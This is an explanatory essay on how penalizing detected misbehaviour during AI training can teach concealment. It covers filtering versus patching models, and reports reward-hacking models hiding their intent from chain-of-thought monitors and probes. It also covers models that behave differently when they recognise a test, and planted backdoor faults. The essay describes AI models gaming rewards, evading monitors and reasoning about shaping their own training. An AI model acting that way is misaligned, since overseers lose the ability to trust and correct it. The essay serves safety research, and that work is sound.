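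Publishing a detector lets attackers test malicious packages against it in private. If each new version of a package had an independent 20 percent chance of passing, an attacker who tried ten versions would have an 89 percent chance of finding at least one that passes, and could submit only that one. Real attackers might have a lower chance, because versions of the same program are rarely independent. Publication also helps honest programmers, who will usually fix an accidental security flaw once a tool reports it, so it works better against accidental flaws than against deliberate attacks.

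Makers can also submit a different model to a public test from the one they release. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, recounts how Meta submitted an "experimental" chat model in April 2025 to LMArena, a leaderboard on which people compare models' answers. The model briefly ranked second, but Meta released a different version of Llama 4 Maverick to the public. LMArena said Meta had not followed its policy as expected. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and revised its rules.

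### Discarding a model or correcting it

The March 2025 essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues for filtering, using less favorable numbers. In its example, a developer has a list of ideas for training an AI that behaves as intended, but 90 percent of them produce a bad model. A test passes 90 percent of good models and fails 90 percent of bad ones. The essay also assumes that any bad model that fails has nearly the same parameters as a bad model that passes, so a small adjustment to the failing model would get it past the test.

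If the developer penalizes failure during training, about 10 percent of the resulting models would be good by the essay's estimate, the same as without the test. The essay presents this figure as a judgment, because nobody can be sure how the penalty would change training. If the developer instead saves the test for the end, discards any model that fails and starts again with another idea, Bayes' rule gives a 50 percent chance that the model that finally passes is good.

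That result depends on discarding models that fail. If a developer instead patches a failing model and retests it, up to ten times, a bad model gets as many chances to pass as the attacker with ten versions. The essay also concedes that real developers choose what to try next based on earlier scores, not at random. This can gradually fit their methods to the test, though the essay considers it a much smaller problem than training on the test.

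Discarding models is expensive. With the essay's numbers, only 18 percent of models pass, so a developer needs about 5.6 training runs on average to get one that does. At $10 billion a run, an illustrative figure from a reply to the essay, that costs about $56 billion.

The test also can't make up for poor ideas. If only 1 percent of models are good and good models are twice as likely to pass as bad ones, about 2 percent of those that pass will be good. One commenter pointed out that ideas probably succeed or fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that a fifth of the ideas work and an even chance that none do. A developer who keeps going until a model passes will get a good one 69 percent of the time if some ideas work, and never if none do. The overall chance is then about 35 percent, compared with 50 percent if each idea independently had a 10 percent chance of working. A long series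 of failures is a sign that the ideas are bad, and a reason to distrust the model that eventually passes.

The reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, rejects any general rule. The odds of harm among models that pass equal the survival ratio times the odds before the test, and training on the test can change both. In the reply's example, a developer asks a model whether it is aligned, meaning whether it shares its developers' aims, while it is still too weak to lie well. The developer keeps only models that say yes, then trains them in a way that makes progress easier for honest models than for dishonest ones. By the end every model says yes, so the question is useless as a test, but more of the models may be good. With the essay's numbers, this training would have to raise the share of good models from 10 to 50 percent to match filtering.

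Training on a poor signal can also lower the share of good models. In the reply's example, training rewards models for confessing few mistakes, so a mostly sound model that admits its small faults would score worse than a bad model that never admits anything. The reply recommends using good tests on throwaway training runs to learn which methods tend to produce good models before starting the run that matters.

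The two essays agree on the arithmetic. They disagree about whether a penalty can change what a model becomes or only how it appears on the test, which is an empirical question.

### Penalties on reasoning and internal activity

In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported on a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. It often stated its intention to cheat in its chain of thought, and a second model that read this reasoning caught much more of the cheating than one that saw only the actions. When the researchers penalized these statements, most of the cheating continued, but the model learned to hide its intent, so its reasoning no longer reliably showed what it was doing.

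A penalty can also come from a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, published in February 2026, studied probes for deception in a coding task where models tended to cheat. Training could produce honest models when the penalty was strong and the model was strongly constrained to stay close to the reference model. With weaker settings, some models kept cheating in ways the probe no longer flagged. Even without a penalty, a probe could stop working because training changed the internal activity it was trained on.

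A simple comparison suggests why the settings matter. Let $q$ be the average reward for an honest attempt and $s$ the reward for a cheat that nobody penalizes. If a detector catches an open cheat with probability $d$ and the penalty is $P$, open cheating earns $s - dP$. Concealed cheating earns $s - k$, where $k$ is whatever the concealment costs. Training favors honesty over both only if

$$q > s - dP \quad\text{and}\quad q > s - k.$$

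Suppose $q$ is 0.6, $s$ is 1, $d$ is 0.8 and $P$ is 1. With the penalty, open cheating earns only 0.2, less than the 0.6 that honest work earns. But if concealment subtracts $k$ = 0.1, concealed cheating earns 0.9, which is more than honest work. A larger penalty would not help, because $P$ doesn't appear in the second condition. The developer has to raise $k$ above 0.4 or make honest work more successful. A pull toward the reference model can raise $k$ if concealment requires a larger change to the model than honesty does.

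This may also be why a strong penalty based on an internal detector removed most of the cheating for Jiang and colleagues. But a good result in one training run doesn't show that concealment will be difficult in another.

### Models that react to being tested

Training can also make models reason more about tests even when no detector penalizes them. In March 2026 OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which examined part of the training of its model o3. Metagaming means reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor a task, beyond what the task itself describes. This part of the training rewarded ability and included no alignment tests. Yet when OpenAI gave the model such tests separately, the share of attempts in which it wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent over this part of the training. Metagaming also rose in a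 test where the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the growth.

OpenAI then compared the model at the end of this stage with the released version, which had also received safety training. In a test that tempts a model to falsify logs, misbehavior fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent, and metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or not to write down its thoughts about the test. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell these apart. In another test, the model found out that a high score would have unwelcome consequences, such as the removal of some of its abilities. In the released version, metagaming on this test rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent, and misbehavior from 1.7 to 10.8 percent.

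Reasoning about a test does no harm by itself, and OpenAI found metagaming alongside both good and bad behavior. Ferrara describes when it becomes a problem by comparing AI models to Volkswagen's emissions software. In car regulation, such software is called a defeat device. An AI model has one if it meets three conditions:

1. Some feature of the input differs between testing and ordinary use.
2. The model behaves differently depending on that feature, and neither the model nor its operator discloses this.
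3. The model does better in testing than in use by the test's own standard.

A filter that openly refuses dangerous requests does not qualify, nor does a model that simply does worse on unfamiliar inputs. Of the 30 cases Ferrara collected, 19 arose in training and people built in the other 11. These numbers don't show how often such behavior arises, because Ferrara chose the cases to illustrate different types. In some cases, the researchers had told the model about its training, so it is open to dispute whether the behavior arose by itself.

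Ferrara proposes looking for defeat devices by keeping a task the same and changing one kind of cue at a time, such as the format of the prompt, who seems to be asking, or signs of monitoring. A large change in behavior would suggest which cue the model responds to. The small test by peralice made this kind of comparison by adding one line to a task. Ferrara has not yet tried the full method, which would miss any cue outside the five kinds on its list.

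A developer could instead try to stop the model from recognizing a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, trains a classifier to guess from activity in the model's last layer which of two settings the model is in. Meanwhile, the model trains to do its task while making the classifier fail. The model minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \lambda L_{\text{classifier}},$$

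where each $L$ on the right is an error and $\lambda$ sets how hard training works to confuse the classifier. The idea follows from Santos-Grueiro's earlier bound, by which a model with less information about whether it is in a test can differ less between testing and use.

The experiments used two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and three planted faults: agreeing with users who believed in a flat earth, writing insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year, and revealing a secret string in a debugging mode. The training could suppress these faults without measurable loss of usefulness, but the classifier did not reliably show when it had done so. In one model, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance at about half the pressure needed to stop the model from agreeing with flat-earthers. The insecure code disappeared while the classifier could still tell the settings apart.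 In some runs, a fault disappeared and then returned as the pressure increased.

This method also trains the model against a detector, so the model might keep the information in a form that the classifier can't detect. Santos-Grueiro therefore claims only that the method makes such behavior harder. The developer also has to know roughly what the relevant cue is, because the method needs pairs of prompts that differ only in that cue. Nor can the developer remove all information about the setting, because the model needs some of it to do its work.

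A model could also adjust its behavior to influence its own training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that a bad action might be reinforced and become more likely in later models. The researchers had not tried to provoke this reasoning, and the tasks didn't mention training. In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted.

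The same reasoning could protect bad goals, which is how the schemer in the essay on AI motivations gets through training. Højmark and Newman guess that GLM-5.3's reasoning came from metagaming and the pursuit of reward during reinforcement learning. They want researchers to study such reasoning throughout training, when it is most concerning, not only in the finished model. They also urge developers who find it during training to report it publicly.

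### Keeping a signal useful

One remedy is a held-out signal, a measurement used to judge candidates but never to train them. Visible reasoning is an obvious choice. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes it as an imperfect but promising way to detect an intention to misbehave, warns that it may be fragile, and asks developers to consider how their training decisions affect it. OpenAI warns that training against reasoning or probes may teach a model to avoid detection, so it is using what models still write about tests to check other detection methods.

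The main drawback of holding a signal out of training is that the developer can't use it to correct the model. If the signal shows that a model is bad, the developer has to discard the model or find a remedy that doesn't depend on the signal. Using the signal to choose between many training methods also makes it less reliable, though probably more slowly than training on it directly.

A held-out signal can also lose its value if it resembles one used in training. In the earlier example, a held-out detector that catches 80 percent of bad candidates leaves a bad share of 18 percent. If training against a similar detector has halved that catch rate, the bad share is 40 percent. A developer can check for this by planting faults, training against one detector, and measuring how well the others catch the faults that remain. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a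 way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help explain such results. Measuring a concealed trait would still require some signal that reveals it.

Another remedy is to rotate the checks. Suppose a registry draws at random from ten checks, each of which catches 80 percent of attacks that aren't prepared for it and none of those that are. An attack prepared for five of them passes a random check 60 percent of the time, but passes five draws in a row only about 8 percent of the time. It would pass every time if the registry always used the same check and the attack was prepared for it.

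This approach would cause false alarms for the registry. If each check wrongly rejects 10 percent of honest packages, independently of the others, only 59 percent will pass all five. Someone also has to keep writing new checks as attackers learn the old ones, and candidates that faced different checks are harder to compare. Rotation helps less in training, because a model that receives penalties from all ten checks can learn to avoid all ten.

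The most durable signals are those that harmful behavior can't change without doing less harm, which makes $k$ large. A program that steals 10 gigabytes of company files has to send them somewhere. If the network allows it only 10 megabytes a day, the theft takes about 1,000 days, though that limit would not stop the theft of a password. A document converter could run with no network access, but an email tool could not. For a tool like postmark-mcp, the mail service could keep its own list of recipients. The recipient of the secret copy would have to appear on that list, because the service can't deliver a message without an address. Someone would still have to compare the list with the recipients the user intended, and the list would contain private information.

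Security tests can work similarly for neglected flaws. If a trainer attacks each program with the same few inputs, a model can earn the reward by handling only those. If the trainer generates new attacks for every attempt, adding the missing safety check may become the easiest way to pass. Training on the signal then does what the trainer wants, at least for the kinds of attack the generator covers. The trainer has to run more tests and keep widening their range.

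An AI model's visible reasoning is hard to alter when a harmful task is too difficult for the model to complete without writing out the steps, because a model that hid its reasoning could no longer do the harm. This protection covers only some behavior. OpenAI notes that metagaming may not need to appear in writing, even while the reasoning remains a good guide to other things. The protection also depends on models continuing to need written reasoning for difficult work. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported for the UK AI Security Institute in December that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.
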